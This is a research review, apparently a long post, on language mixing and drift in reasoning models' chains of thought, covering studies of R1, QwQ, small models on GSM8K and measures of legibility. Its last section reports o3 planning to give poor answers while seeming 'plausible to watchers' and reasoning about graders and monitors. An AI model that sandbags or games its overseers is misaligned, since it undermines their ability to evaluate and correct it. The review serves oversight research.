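The results for DeepSeek's models seem to contradict DeepSeek's account. R1-Zero, the model known for mixing languages, switched languages in fewer answers than R1, which DeepSeek had trained not to switch. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because they used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. If a model has a 0.1% chance of switching at each of 1,000 tokens, it will switch at least once in 63% of sampled answers, but never under greedy decoding. *DeepSeek-R1* also warns that greedy decoding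 makes long answers repetitive and makes results vary a lot between versions of a model.

By DeepSeek's measure, the share of words in the target language, R1 was more consistent than R1-Zero even in Li and colleagues' test. R1-Zero wrote 0.82% of its tokens in the other language, more than twice R1's share. However, its mixed answers contained about two switches each, while R1's contained about 16. R1-Zero therefore seems to have occasionally moved into another language and stayed there for a while, whereas R1 often inserted a word or two. R1's pattern is to be expected from a reward based on the share of words, which hardly penalises a single foreign term but does penalise a foreign paragraph.

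Li and colleagues also followed one small, 1.5-billion-parameter model through GRPO training. On English problems, the share of its responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 73% after 800 steps and 100% after 1,800. At the first four checkpoints, mixed responses scored higher than monolingual ones, so GRPO would have made mixing more likely.

That explanation does not cover the whole run. At 1,200 steps, monolingual responses scored higher (0.61 against 0.56), yet they had disappeared by the next checkpoint. The samples may have been very small, since all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/64. The model is also unusual, because none of the larger models trained with RLVR switched to Chinese in more than 0.6% of their answers to English prompts.

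### Blocking and guiding the switches

To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from writing any English words in its answers to Chinese prompts. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 problems out of 500, which is too large a drop to be chance. But on 118 fill-in problems from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance examination, the model did better when it could write only Chinese.

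Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's knowledge in each language. Gaokao problems probably appear mostly in Chinese in its training data, and without restrictions it solved more of them when prompted in Chinese (87.7%) than in English (84.3%). On MATH500 it did slightly better in English. The model still switched to English on Gaokao problems, where this lowered its accuracy, so its switching was not well adapted to the task.

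Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking a language can itself disrupt the model's reasoning. QwQ-32B-Preview often ends a Chinese answer with the English words "Final Answer" and tends to begin a check of its work with "wait a minute". When it cannot write one of these phrases, it has to continue with something it would rarely have written, and it may skip the check altogether. This disruption may account for some of the 5.6 points.

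In a finer test, the researchers changed one language switch at a time. They generated complete answers with and without a switch at a given point, either blocking a switch the model was about to make or forcing one. They labelled 2,670 such points on Gaokao problems. Switching made no difference to whether the answer was right at 76% of them, helped at 14% and hurt at 10%. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations which switches would help, and used it to allow, block or force switches as the model wrote.

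With this guidance, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on the Gaokao problems, averaged over five random divisions of the data. Each division left only about 100 MATH500 problems and 24 Gaokao problems for testing, so the average gains amount to fewer than two problems on MATH500 and less than one on Gaokao. On AIME 2024, the best result was a gain of 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30. The experiment suggests that some switches are useful and partly predictable, but it provides little evidence of how useful they are.

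Studies that only compare mixed and unmixed answers disagree. Xie and colleagues found in an experiment with logic puzzles that responses without mixing were more accurate. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) examined more than 80,000 chains of thought and found that correct answers were associated with accurate switching and a more even mix of languages, while very frequent switching was associated with wrong answers. Such correlations are hard to interpret because a model may switch more often when a problem is hard for it. Li and colleagues describe cases in which QwQ-32B-Preview got stuck, switched entirely to English and usually still failed.

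### Difficulty, script and the model's strongest language

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) studied a wider range of languages, using multiple-choice questions in 15 languages and logic puzzles in six. In the puzzles, every character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model has to work out which characters lie. The researchers made the puzzles harder by adding characters, from two up to eight.

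They identified the language of each line in a chain of thought and summarised the result by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the share of lines in language $\ell$. If every line is in one language, $H$ is 0. With natural logarithms, a chain that is 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French has an entropy of 1.03. This measure differs from a count of switches between languages. If a model answers a Hindi question entirely in English, $H$ is 0, and a single English word in a Chinese line may not affect $H$.

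Entropy was highest when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese, and it mostly rose with difficulty. For a distilled model with 70 billion parameters, it went from 0.11 in elementary mathematics to 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. It was also higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects, although the models did not find those subjects clearly harder. (A program that identifies languages line by line may also make more mistakes on lines full of symbols.)

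Distilled models had higher entropy than the models they were made from. The 70-billion-parameter model, for example, had an entropy of 0.23, compared with 0.07 before distillation. Distillation is a form of imitation, so a model can pick up language mixing from another model's reasoning without any reinforcement learning of its own. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, mixed languages despite the language-consistency reward.

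Wang and colleagues then restricted three distilled models to particular scripts. Making them reason about Hindi puzzles in Latin script, presumably mostly in English, raised their accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unrestricted reasoning. Using the script of the question gave the worst results for Hindi, Arabic and Japanese. For English, French and Chinese, the usual script was best. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one of them, although one would expect it to be better if the models gained from combining languages. The results fit the simpler explanation that a model reasons best in a language it knows well.

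The model's internal activations seem to favour the same languages as its written reasoning. The researchers used the *logit lens*, which shows the output tokens that the activations at each layer would make most likely. For Hindi puzzles, these tokens were mostly in Latin script in the 70-billion-parameter model, and Hindi script appeared only in the layers near the end. As the puzzles got harder, the share of each script in the layers rose and fell with its share in the written reasoning, with correlations between 0.72 and nearly 1. However, there were at most seven levels of difficulty, and any two quantities that change steadily with difficulty will be highly correlated.

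In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose a language for each problem. They first had each model translate its own reasoning on 200 questions into 30 languages and learn to reason in any of them on request. The model then attempted new problems both in English and in another language. The researchers kept the version with the better answer, threw out ties and fine-tuned the original model on the versions they kept. This is close to rejection fine-tuning and uses no explanations from a stronger model, although the researchers used known answers and a judge model to choose which version to keep.

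On school mathematics in ten languages, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 77.7% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 84.0% to 84.4% for one with 32 billion. One of the weaker models, a distilled version of Llama, gained nearly 12 points. The benefit probably shrinks in larger models because their accuracy varies less between languages. The smallest model solved 27% of the Swahili problems and 88% of the English ones, while the largest solved 72% and 89%.

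Ye and colleagues found that reasoning in a culture's own language helps models answer questions about its customs, and they argue that this benefit persists as models grow. When the 32-billion-parameter model chose its language, it recalled fewer cultural facts per answer, but 57% of them were correct, compared with 46% otherwise. However, this model had the smallest overall gains, at 0.7 points on both cultural tests, so the evidence that the benefit persists in larger models is mixed.

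The training in *x1* added no new cultural facts. The models had already learned their cultural knowledge from human text, but they could retrieve it more easily in one language than in another. Switching languages can therefore improve an answer considerably even when the model has learned nothing that people don't know.

### Possible causes of mixing

One explanation is that some terms are shorter or more exact in another language. In a Chinese answer about converting the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, QwQ-32B-Preview used the English word "undefined" for a division by zero. Li and colleagues say the usual Chinese equivalents are more ambiguous, because one can also mean "meaningless" and the other can suggest that nobody has defined the term yet. Each also takes two tokens, while "undefined" takes one.

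Greater exactness is a more plausible benefit of switching languages than shorter answers. If each of the seven switches in a typical answer saved one token, a 1,580-token answer would be less than 0.5% shorter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also not rewarded for brevity, and its answers grew much longer during training.

Patterns in the training data probably explain more of the mixing. Technical writing in many countries uses English terms, and phrases such as "Final Answer" may come from English fine-tuning examples. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes R1-Zero's mixing to a base model trained mostly on Chinese and English text. This explanation fits the direction of the switches. If QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages to use the best term, it should sometimes have switched from English to Chinese. It almost never did, and it kept switching to English on Gaokao problems, where Chinese worked better.

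Language mixing can also become more common without helping the model, because GRPO reinforces every token of a successful attempt equally. Suppose that a model checks its work in 40 of 100 attempts and always starts the check with an English phrase. Checking raises the success rate from 30% to 50%, but the phrase itself has no effect. Then 20 of the 40 attempts with the phrase succeed, as do 18 of the other 60, so the phrase appears in 53% of successes (20 of 38) and 32% of failures (20 of 62). By the formula that Abdulsalam and colleagues derived, GRPO will make the phrase more common.

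A language switch unrelated to success could also become more common for a while by chance. These causes can all act at once. Habit makes the first switches likely, and reinforcement learning then makes switches more common if they help or occur alongside something else that helps.

### Human words in an unusual mixture

Every word in these chains of thought comes from a human language, and a bilingual reader can usually follow them. Many of the switches resemble those of bilingual people, who may use the English name of a theorem because they learned it in English. Others have no obvious purpose. In an English solution to a puzzle about an invented currency, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "the consistent result is" in Chinese, which any Chinese reader would understand, and then continued in English.

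People mix languages much less often in writing than in speech, so a chain of thought that changes language 16 times may look unlike almost any human writing in a model's training data. But a base model can already mix languages, as Qwen2.5-32B did in 14.8% of its Chinese answers before any reinforcement learning. Mixing languages doesn't make an idea new, because a translation into one language would express the same idea.

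Reinforcement learning can also change how often a model uses certain words within one language, without adding new ones. In R1-Zero, a group of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that "wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after about 8,000 training steps. The model came to use this ordinary word for an ordinary purpose, to reconsider a step in its reasoning.

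Language mixing is therefore good evidence that rewarding only the outcome does not constrain the form of the reasoning, but it is poor evidence of new concepts. It would be more interesting if a borrowed word acquired a new meaning, as the English word "handy" did when German speakers began to use it for a mobile phone. For example, a model might start writing "undefined" in its Chinese reasoning whenever a method failed. Counting how often a model switches languages would not reveal such a change, which is a form of language drift and could happen just as well in a chain of thought written entirely in English.

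## Theorems and training runs on language drift

A model can drift away from human language just by giving familiar words new meanings. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define drift mathematically, prove three theorems about when training allows it, and look for it in small models they trained.

### Codes that agents invented

Researchers noticed drift before reasoning models existed, in agents (programs that learn to act for a reward) that could send each other messages. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) describes a game in which one agent sees two objects and describes one, and another agent has to point to the right one. In pilot experiments the agents learned codes that worked, but the symbols did not necessarily correspond to meanings in human language. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2018 experiment by Mordatch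 and Abbeel in which agents that started with no language invented codes from abstract symbols, which they combined much as people combine words. Reinforcement learning can therefore create new words, at least when the learner starts with no human language.

Language models start with a human language, and so did the agents in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). These agents first imitated negotiations between people, then practised bargaining for reward. The researchers alternated this reinforcement learning with more imitation to keep the agents from diverging from human language.

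*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, distinguishes *pragmatic drift* from drift in grammar and in meaning. In pragmatic drift, a speaker and a listener adapt to each other and come to interpret messages differently from people. Lazaridou and colleagues measured it in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) by comparing a speaker's trained partner with human listeners. In one version of their game, the partner identified the right target 96% of the time, compared with 88% for the humans.

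In a reasoning model, the same network writes the chain of thought and then reads it to produce the answer, without a partner. Training adjusts the writing and the reading together, so the model could in principle come to use a word with a private meaning.

### Drift as a distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller treat a model $\pi$ as a probability distribution over pairs $(z, y)$, where $z$ is a chain of thought and $y$ a final answer, given a prompt $x$. They compare it with $P$, the distribution of what people would write. Language drift is the expected KL divergence between the two:

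$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Nobody can compute $P$, and Sullivan and Koller use it only as a fixed reference in their proofs.

The order of $P$ and $\pi$ matters because the sum gives most weight to what people often write. Drift is therefore large when the model has almost stopped writing something that people still write, and it is much less sensitive to text that only the model writes. For example, a model that writes exactly like people in half of its attempts and produces gibberish in the other half gives each human text half the probability that people give it, so its drift is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. But a model that always wrote the same flawless English solution to a problem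 would have infinite drift, because it would never write the other solutions that people write.

Sullivan and Koller compare their measure to the one Shenfeld and colleagues used for forgetting, and this comparison is probably the best way to understand it. It measures how far a model has lost the ability to produce the full range of human writing, not how strange its text looks.

The divergence also has two parts:

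$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi) = D_{KL}\big(P(z \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P(y \mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The term in $z$ alone measures drift in the chain of thought, and the term in $y$ measures drift in the answers that follow a given chain of thought. The theorems are about the sum of the two, but people who worry that a model's reasoning will become unreadable care mostly about the term in $z$.

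### What each kind of training allows

Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit in reinforcement learning. They represent a training run as any sequence of models in which the expected reward never falls, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model always answered each problem with the chain of thought that people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. It would earn the highest possible reward. If this model is mixed with the starting model and the starting model's share shrinks, the reward never falls, while the drift keeps growing. When the share is 1%, drift has risen by about $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, and each further tenfold reduction in the share adds about 2.3 nats.

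However, the proof would also work with the clearest English solution to each problem in place of the strangest text. Drift would still grow without limit, because the model would stop writing anything else. A reward for the answer alone does nothing to discourage strange reasoning, but this is already clear from the formula for the reward, so the theorem adds little.

Sullivan and Koller say that reinforcement learning permits drift but does not necessarily cause it. Their definition of a training run includes a sudden jump from the starting model to any other model that gets at least as much reward. GRPO cannot make such a jump because it reinforces only what the model writes, and, according to RL's Razor, reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the starting model.

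For supervised fine-tuning, they prove that drift has a finite limit. Here a run is any sequence of models whose cross-entropy on the training data never rises. If a model gave almost no probability to something that people write, it would also predict that text badly whenever it came up in the training data, and its loss would rise above the starting value. (The proof assumes that every possible text has some probability, however small, of appearing in the data.)

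The limit can be very large, though. It grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the training data. If a solution appears once in 100 times in human writing but once in a trillion times in the training data, the ratio is 10 billion, and the limit on drift is at least about 10 billion nats. So the theorem does not show that fine-tuned models stay closer to human language in practice. Sullivan and Koller accept that a fine-tuning run may drift further than a reinforcement learning run on the same task.

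### Whether limiting drift limits reward

Their most striking claim is that developers cannot limit drift without also limiting reward. Write $R(\pi)$ for a model's expected reward. The theorem states that for every limit $\epsilon$ on drift there is a looser limit $\delta$ that allows a better model:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\,\le\,\delta} R(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\,\le\,\epsilon} R(\pi)$$

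The best possible model always gives the right answer. People sometimes give other answers, which this model never gives, so its drift is infinite. Any model within the limit $\epsilon$ therefore earns less reward than the best possible model, and mixing in a little of that model raises its reward. If the original model already had the highest reward possible within the limit, the mixture must exceed the limit.

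The argument is correct, but it says nothing about strange language. Take a problem for which people give the right answer with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.4, and suppose that the model's chain of thought matches human writing exactly:

| Model's probability for the right answer | Expected reward | Drift in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1.2 |
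| 99.9% | 0.999 | 2.1 |
| 99.99% | 0.9999 | 3.0 |

All the drift here comes from the model making fewer mistakes than people do. Once the model is nearly certain, every tenfold cut in its error rate adds about 0.9 nats of drift, with no upper limit, even though it writes perfect English throughout. Limiting drift might sacrifice little reward, since in the table a developer who capped it at 3.0 nats would lose one ten-thousandth of the possible reward. Sullivan and Koller say that they have not established how steep the trade-off between drift and reward is for real tasks, and any practical conclusion depends on that.

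The theorem is false if only changes in the chain of thought count as drift. A model could write each chain of thought with exactly the probability that a person would, always follow it with the right answer, and earn the full reward without drifting. Sullivan and Koller concede this, but argue that such a model would still have drifted in another sense. On a problem that people usually get wrong, it would write people's faulty reasoning and then give the right answer, so its words could no longer have their usual meaning.

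That would be a problem for anyone relying on the reasoning. But people sometimes succeed even on hard problems, so the model could instead write only the chains of thought that people write when they get the answer right. A reader could take most of those at face value. By Sullivan and Koller's measure, this model would also have infinite drift, because it would never write the unsuccessful ones.

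This model's drift would be finite if the two distributions were swapped. $D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P)$ is then minus the logarithm of the human success rate, which is 0.5 nats if people succeed 60% of the time and 13.8 if they succeed once in a million attempts. A result that Shenfeld and colleagues proved about discarding wrong samples implies that no model that is always right can be closer to human writing by this measure. A developer could therefore set a limit on this kind of drift that would not reduce reward. The KL penalty in standard GRPO uses the same direction, but it measures distance from a reference model instead of from human writing.

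None of this helps much with problems that almost no one could solve. If the human success rate is one in $10^{100}$, the closest successful model is 230 nats away, and human writing contains few examples of how such a model should reason. The worry about frontier tasks may be justified in these cases, though not by the theorem.

There is little experimental evidence for a trade-off. Sullivan and Koller did not test this theorem, but they suggest that it may explain the slight drop in programming performance that DeepSeek saw from its language-consistency reward. By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewarding a small model only for accuracy reduced its language consistency to zero, and adding a reward for consistency fixed this without reducing accuracy.

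### Three small models on school mathematics

The theorems don't establish when drift actually happens. Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that when a base model can already do a task, reinforcement learning only sharpens its behaviour and hardly changes its language. When the task is novel, they suggest, the model has to discover new behaviour, and new ways of writing develop as a side effect.

To test this, they trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on the school word problems of GSM8K. They chose this task because it was hard for the models but came with written solutions for supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model on those solutions and, separately, trained it by reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. They used five random seeds for each model and method, for a total of 30 runs.

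They could not measure drift itself, so they measured legibility. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and asked three small models trained to follow instructions to guess the answer it was leading to, without seeing the problem. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The method is partly adapted from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026).

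A further test used the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training as readers. In the table, a negative legibility figure means reinforcement learning produced less legible reasoning than fine-tuning did. The figures are areas under a curve of differences, so their signs and relative sizes are easier to interpret than their absolute values.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
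|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the base model | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Difference in legibility, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Difference in legibility, versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Difference in legibility to other runs, best versions | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
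| Difference in legibility to other runs, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

After answering, the base models went on to make up and answer further questions, and the reward depended only on the last answer. The table therefore counts a base model as correct if either its first or its last answer is right. Judged by the last answer alone, Qwen rose from 20% to 79%, and about two thirds of that gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma gained mostly in other ways, which Sullivan and Koller take as a clear sign of new behaviour.

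The results fit the hypothesis. Llama and Gemma became harder to read under reinforcement learning than under fine-tuning, and Qwen did not. Separate runs of Llama and Gemma also became less legible to one another. Sullivan and Koller think this suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. If that also happens in large models, a second model with the same training might be a poor monitor for the first.

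### Other reasons for poor legibility

The experiment varied the model and kept the task the same, so the effect of novelty can't be separated from the effects of Qwen's other differences. Qwen is 50% larger than the other two models, comes from a different developer and learned from different data, which probably included many similar problems. A better test would train one model on a familiar task and an unfamiliar one. The two struggling models don't quite fit the pattern either. GSM8K was hardest for Gemma, yet Gemma drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to scarce rewards, because a model that seldom succeeds hardly changes. That is plausible, but three models and one dataset provide little evidence to test it.

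It is also doubtful that the task was novel in the relevant sense. Llama's accuracy nearly tripled, but accuracy on unseen problems also nearly tripled in the run by Yue and colleagues, while the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. A model that solves a problem in 8% of its attempts has a 99.5% chance of solving it at least once in a group of 64, the smallest group that Sullivan and Koller used. They did not report pass@k for large k, so sharpening could also explain Llama's gain.

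The comparison with fine-tuning is uneven. The fine-tuned models imitated tidy solutions written by people, and the instruction-following models that read their reasoning had probably trained on similar text, which would make it easier for them to follow. All five fine-tuning runs also copied the same solutions, so they would be legible to one another even if the reinforcement learning runs had not drifted at all. To show that a run has a private way of writing, one could check whether it follows its own reasoning better than that of its sibling runs.

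Poor reasoning is also hard to follow. In a problem about jewels, Siobhan has 2 fewer than Aaron, who has 25. After reinforcement learning, Llama wrote "2 − 25 = 23". A reader who saw only "2 − 25 =" would reasonably guess −23, not 23. The gap in legibility remains between versions of similar accuracy, but comparing them removes only part of this problem, because two models can be wrong equally often while one makes mistakes that are easier to follow.

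Roytburg and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties in a larger study. They gave two weaker models partial chains of thought from 12 reasoning models, along with the problem, and used only problems that all 12 had solved. Across 84,396 chains, those from more accurate models tended to help the weaker models less, with a correlation of −0.39, and controlling for length barely changed this. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, ranked 11th in how much its chains helped. Its chains were concise and the least repetitive, so they may have skipped steps that a weaker model needs. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third even though it mixes languages. A low score in this kind of test can therefore result from brevity as well as from a change in the language.

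In the samples that Sullivan and Koller print, Llama wrote stiff, repetitive sentences after reinforcement learning, many of them beginning "The number of", but nothing like an invented code. Their main example of a changed meaning comes from a problem in which John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100 before a discount. The model wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount, and correctly gave the cost of the grooming as $70. Sullivan and Koller think it confused the cost of the dog with the cost of the grooming, but it might have used the phrase as clumsy shorthand or made a harmless slip. The model would have to use the phrase this way across many problems to show that it had given it a new meaning, and a reader can still work out what it refers to here.

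### Temperature, divergence and length

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 cohort of the AI safety research programme SPAR, describes an attempt to produce strange reasoning on purpose. The researchers used GRPO to train two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and varied three settings to see which made the text illegible.

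Raising the *temperature* worked best. At temperature $T$, a model picks each token with probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its usual probability. Suppose 100,000 odd tokens are each a billion times less likely than the one sensible token. At a temperature of 1, the model picks an odd one about once in 10,000 tokens. At 1.5, each is only a million times less likely, and the model picks an odd one about once in 11 tokens.

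At a temperature of 1.5, with a small extra reward for unpredictable text, the models in several runs on GSM8K kept or improved their accuracy while writing more and more nonsense. In one solution, the 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly worked out how many weeks of babysitting would pay for a phone, but scattered fragments of program code, emoji and words in several scripts between the steps. Little or none of this happened at a temperature of 1.3 or without the extra reward. In longer training on a larger set of problems, a model trained at a temperature of 1.5 eventually wrote some nonsense even when the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.

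The nonsense did not seem to help the models reach their answers. The necessary steps were nearly always there in plain English, and the researchers conclude that the models had learned to ignore the odd tokens. This makes sense, because if sampling keeps inserting random tokens during training, a model that can reason around them earns more reward than one that gets confused. Text can therefore look very unlike human writing without carrying any knowledge.

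The same odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", also appeared in runs with different random seeds. So at least in this case, drift was partly predictable from the starting model, whereas Sullivan and Koller found that each run drifted differently. They trained at temperatures of 0.3 or 0.5, which make unlikely tokens even rarer, and this probably helps explain why their models' wording stayed so ordinary.

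The SPAR researchers also changed the KL penalty. With a negative coefficient, it becomes a reward for moving away from the starting model. The models often still solved the problems correctly, then added long strings of random or repeated symbols after the answer. This was the easiest way to earn the reward, because symbols added there cannot disrupt the reasoning. A model can therefore have a very large KL divergence from its starting point and still reason in legible English.

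Finally, they thought a length limit might push a model to compress its reasoning into shorthand, so they rewarded the 7-billion-parameter model for keeping close to a set number of tokens. When some problems had a budget of 10 tokens, the model shortened its answers to those problems to about 270 tokens and still got 86.5% right. With a budget of 50 tokens on every problem and longer training, it stopped calculating. One problem asked how many metres ahead a runner finishes in a 200-metre race if he takes 18 seconds and wins by 7 seconds. The model wrote that the speeds "are known", that the time difference "is known", and that the result is 14 metres, but the correct answer is 56. Lowering the budget gradually didn't help much, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

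So the model learned to stop reasoning rather than to reason in shorthand. A length limit did lead to new multi-rule steps in the made-up language of Abdulsalam and colleagues, but there, leaving out a single line could be enough to solve a problem. Word problems in English have no such ready-made shortcut. The SPAR models were small, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, so larger models might still learn to compress their reasoning.

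### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

Drift in a chain of thought matters most if the model depends on the text. Sullivan and Koller tested for this dependence by replacing each model's reasoning with its reasoning about a different problem of similar length. The probability of the original answer fell sharply, by 0.84 to 0.92 in the Qwen runs with reinforcement learning. This shows that the answer depends on the text, but perhaps only on a small part of it. Most chains of thought end by stating the result, so a model that only copied the last number would also show a drop.

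Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, measured the dependence in finer detail. They stop the chain of thought after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record $p_k$, the probability that it gives to the answer it would have reached after the full chain. The *causal importance of reasoning* is

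$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} JS(p_k,\, p_T)$$

Here $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence, between two yes-or-no outcomes with these probabilities. If the model is 90% sure of its answer before it starts to reason and stays 90% sure, the score is 0. If it is 10% sure until the last step and 90% sure afterwards, the score is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

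Their other measure, the *sufficiency of reasoning*, is closer to legibility. The researchers remove the answer from the chain of thought and have a strong model follow the reasoning twice, once with the question and once without. If the model reaches the same answer both times, the reasoning was complete enough to follow without the question. This test is lenient, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

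Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, meaning the model's answer was practically fixed before it began to reason. To confirm this, they trained another copy to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where both measures ended low, this copy did about as well as the model that reasoned, and on the others it was 18 points worse on average.

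Outcome rewards can make a model's reasoning useless to a reader without any language drift. In an extreme case, after training on a number puzzle called futoshiki, a model's reasoning consisted only of the words "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions in its prompt. The phrase is normal English, but it doesn't show how the model found its answer. By contrast, the SPAR runs at high temperature produced bizarre text in which the real reasoning was still visible.

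Both measures could be improved without a loss of accuracy. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, and fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Without this fine-tuning, causal importance ended at about 0.05 and accuracy at about 30%. With 64 or 512 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 and accuracy rose to as much as 63%. In a separate experiment, they used no examples and added one of the two measures to the reward for a correct answer. The reasoning became clearer and more important to the answer, and final accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary reward.

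This result comes from actual training, so it is better evidence than the theorem on drift and reward about what is lost by keeping reasoning readable. But another language model judged sufficiency, so the reward favours reasoning that such a model can follow, even if a person might not. The added reward also didn't reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the starting model almost never succeeded, which are the tasks for which Sullivan and Koller predict the most drift.

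One more result bears on their hypothesis. Yu and colleagues also trained a model on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems. Its accuracy rose from 11%, only slightly above where Llama started on GSM8K, to 56%, a much larger gain than Llama's. Although the task was hard for the model at first, reinforcement learning made its reasoning easier to check, raising causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Sullivan and Koller began with base models, however, whereas this model had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. That earlier imitation of human answers may have helped to keep its reasoning clear.

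## Unusual words in the reasoning of frontier models

The small models that Sullivan and Koller trained wrote clumsy English, but nothing like a private code. OpenAI's o3, a much larger reasoning model released in April 2025, wrote stranger text. In one test it wrote a plan to give poor answers while trying to "appear plausible to watchers", where "watchers" seems to refer to people who might check its work. In another it wrote "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". Both passages come from a 2025 study of o3 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, quotes them and asks what could cause such text.

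Most readers can guess what "watchers" means here, but the other passage seems meaningless. The two may have different causes, and only "watchers" looks like a word whose meaning has changed.

### Word counts and changing meanings

OpenAI explains that the researchers found unusual words by comparing how often each word occurred in o3's reasoning and in general web text, and looking for extreme differences. "Marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning as in web text when o3 answered science questions, and 6,943 times as frequent in tests of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The ratio for "overshadow" reached about 60,000, according to a comment on 1a3orn's later essay *The unintelligibility is ours*.

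These ratios are easy to misread because they don't show how often o3 used a word unless we know how common it is on the web. If "marinade" makes up one word in a million on the web, a ratio of 8,344 means that o3 used it about once in 120 words. If it makes up one word in ten million, o3 used it about once in 1,200. Repetition also affects the ratio, since one chain of thought that repeats a word 50 times counts as much as 50 chains that use it once. The share of chains that contain the word would show more clearly how widespread its use was.

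Counting also tends to miss common words that a model uses with a new meaning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found several of these in o3, but only after reading a lot of its reasoning. They were studying what they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about graders or monitors that are not part of the story a test presents. In this reasoning, o3 used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be observing or grading it.

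They traced these words through part of o3's reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. In the five tests they examined, o3 rarely used the words early on. Later it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the test's story. One of the tests is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. In that test, "scoreboard" could mean the record of the game, which is part of the story, or the system that grades the model, which is outside it.

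This is good evidence that o3's usage changed during reinforcement learning, though the meanings of the words may have changed less than the figures suggest. Someone who starts work in a hospital says "theatre" more often, and usually means an operating room, because they now talk about surgery more. Similarly, o3 reasoned more about oversight as training went on, so it had more reason to use a word like "scoreboard" for a grader. Researchers could separate a change of topic from a change of meaning by checking whether o3 came to use such words for oversight even where an ordinary writer would have chosen "grader" or "test".

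"Redwood" is a clearer case. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed its tests to Redwood Research, an AI safety group that had not written them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the model in their own tests used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and for a wide range of things related to deception, evaluation or alignment. The rate reached 0.35 per 1,000 tokens in one test. The organisation's name had apparently become a general term, as "hoover" did for vacuum cleaners in Britain.

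### Six possible causes

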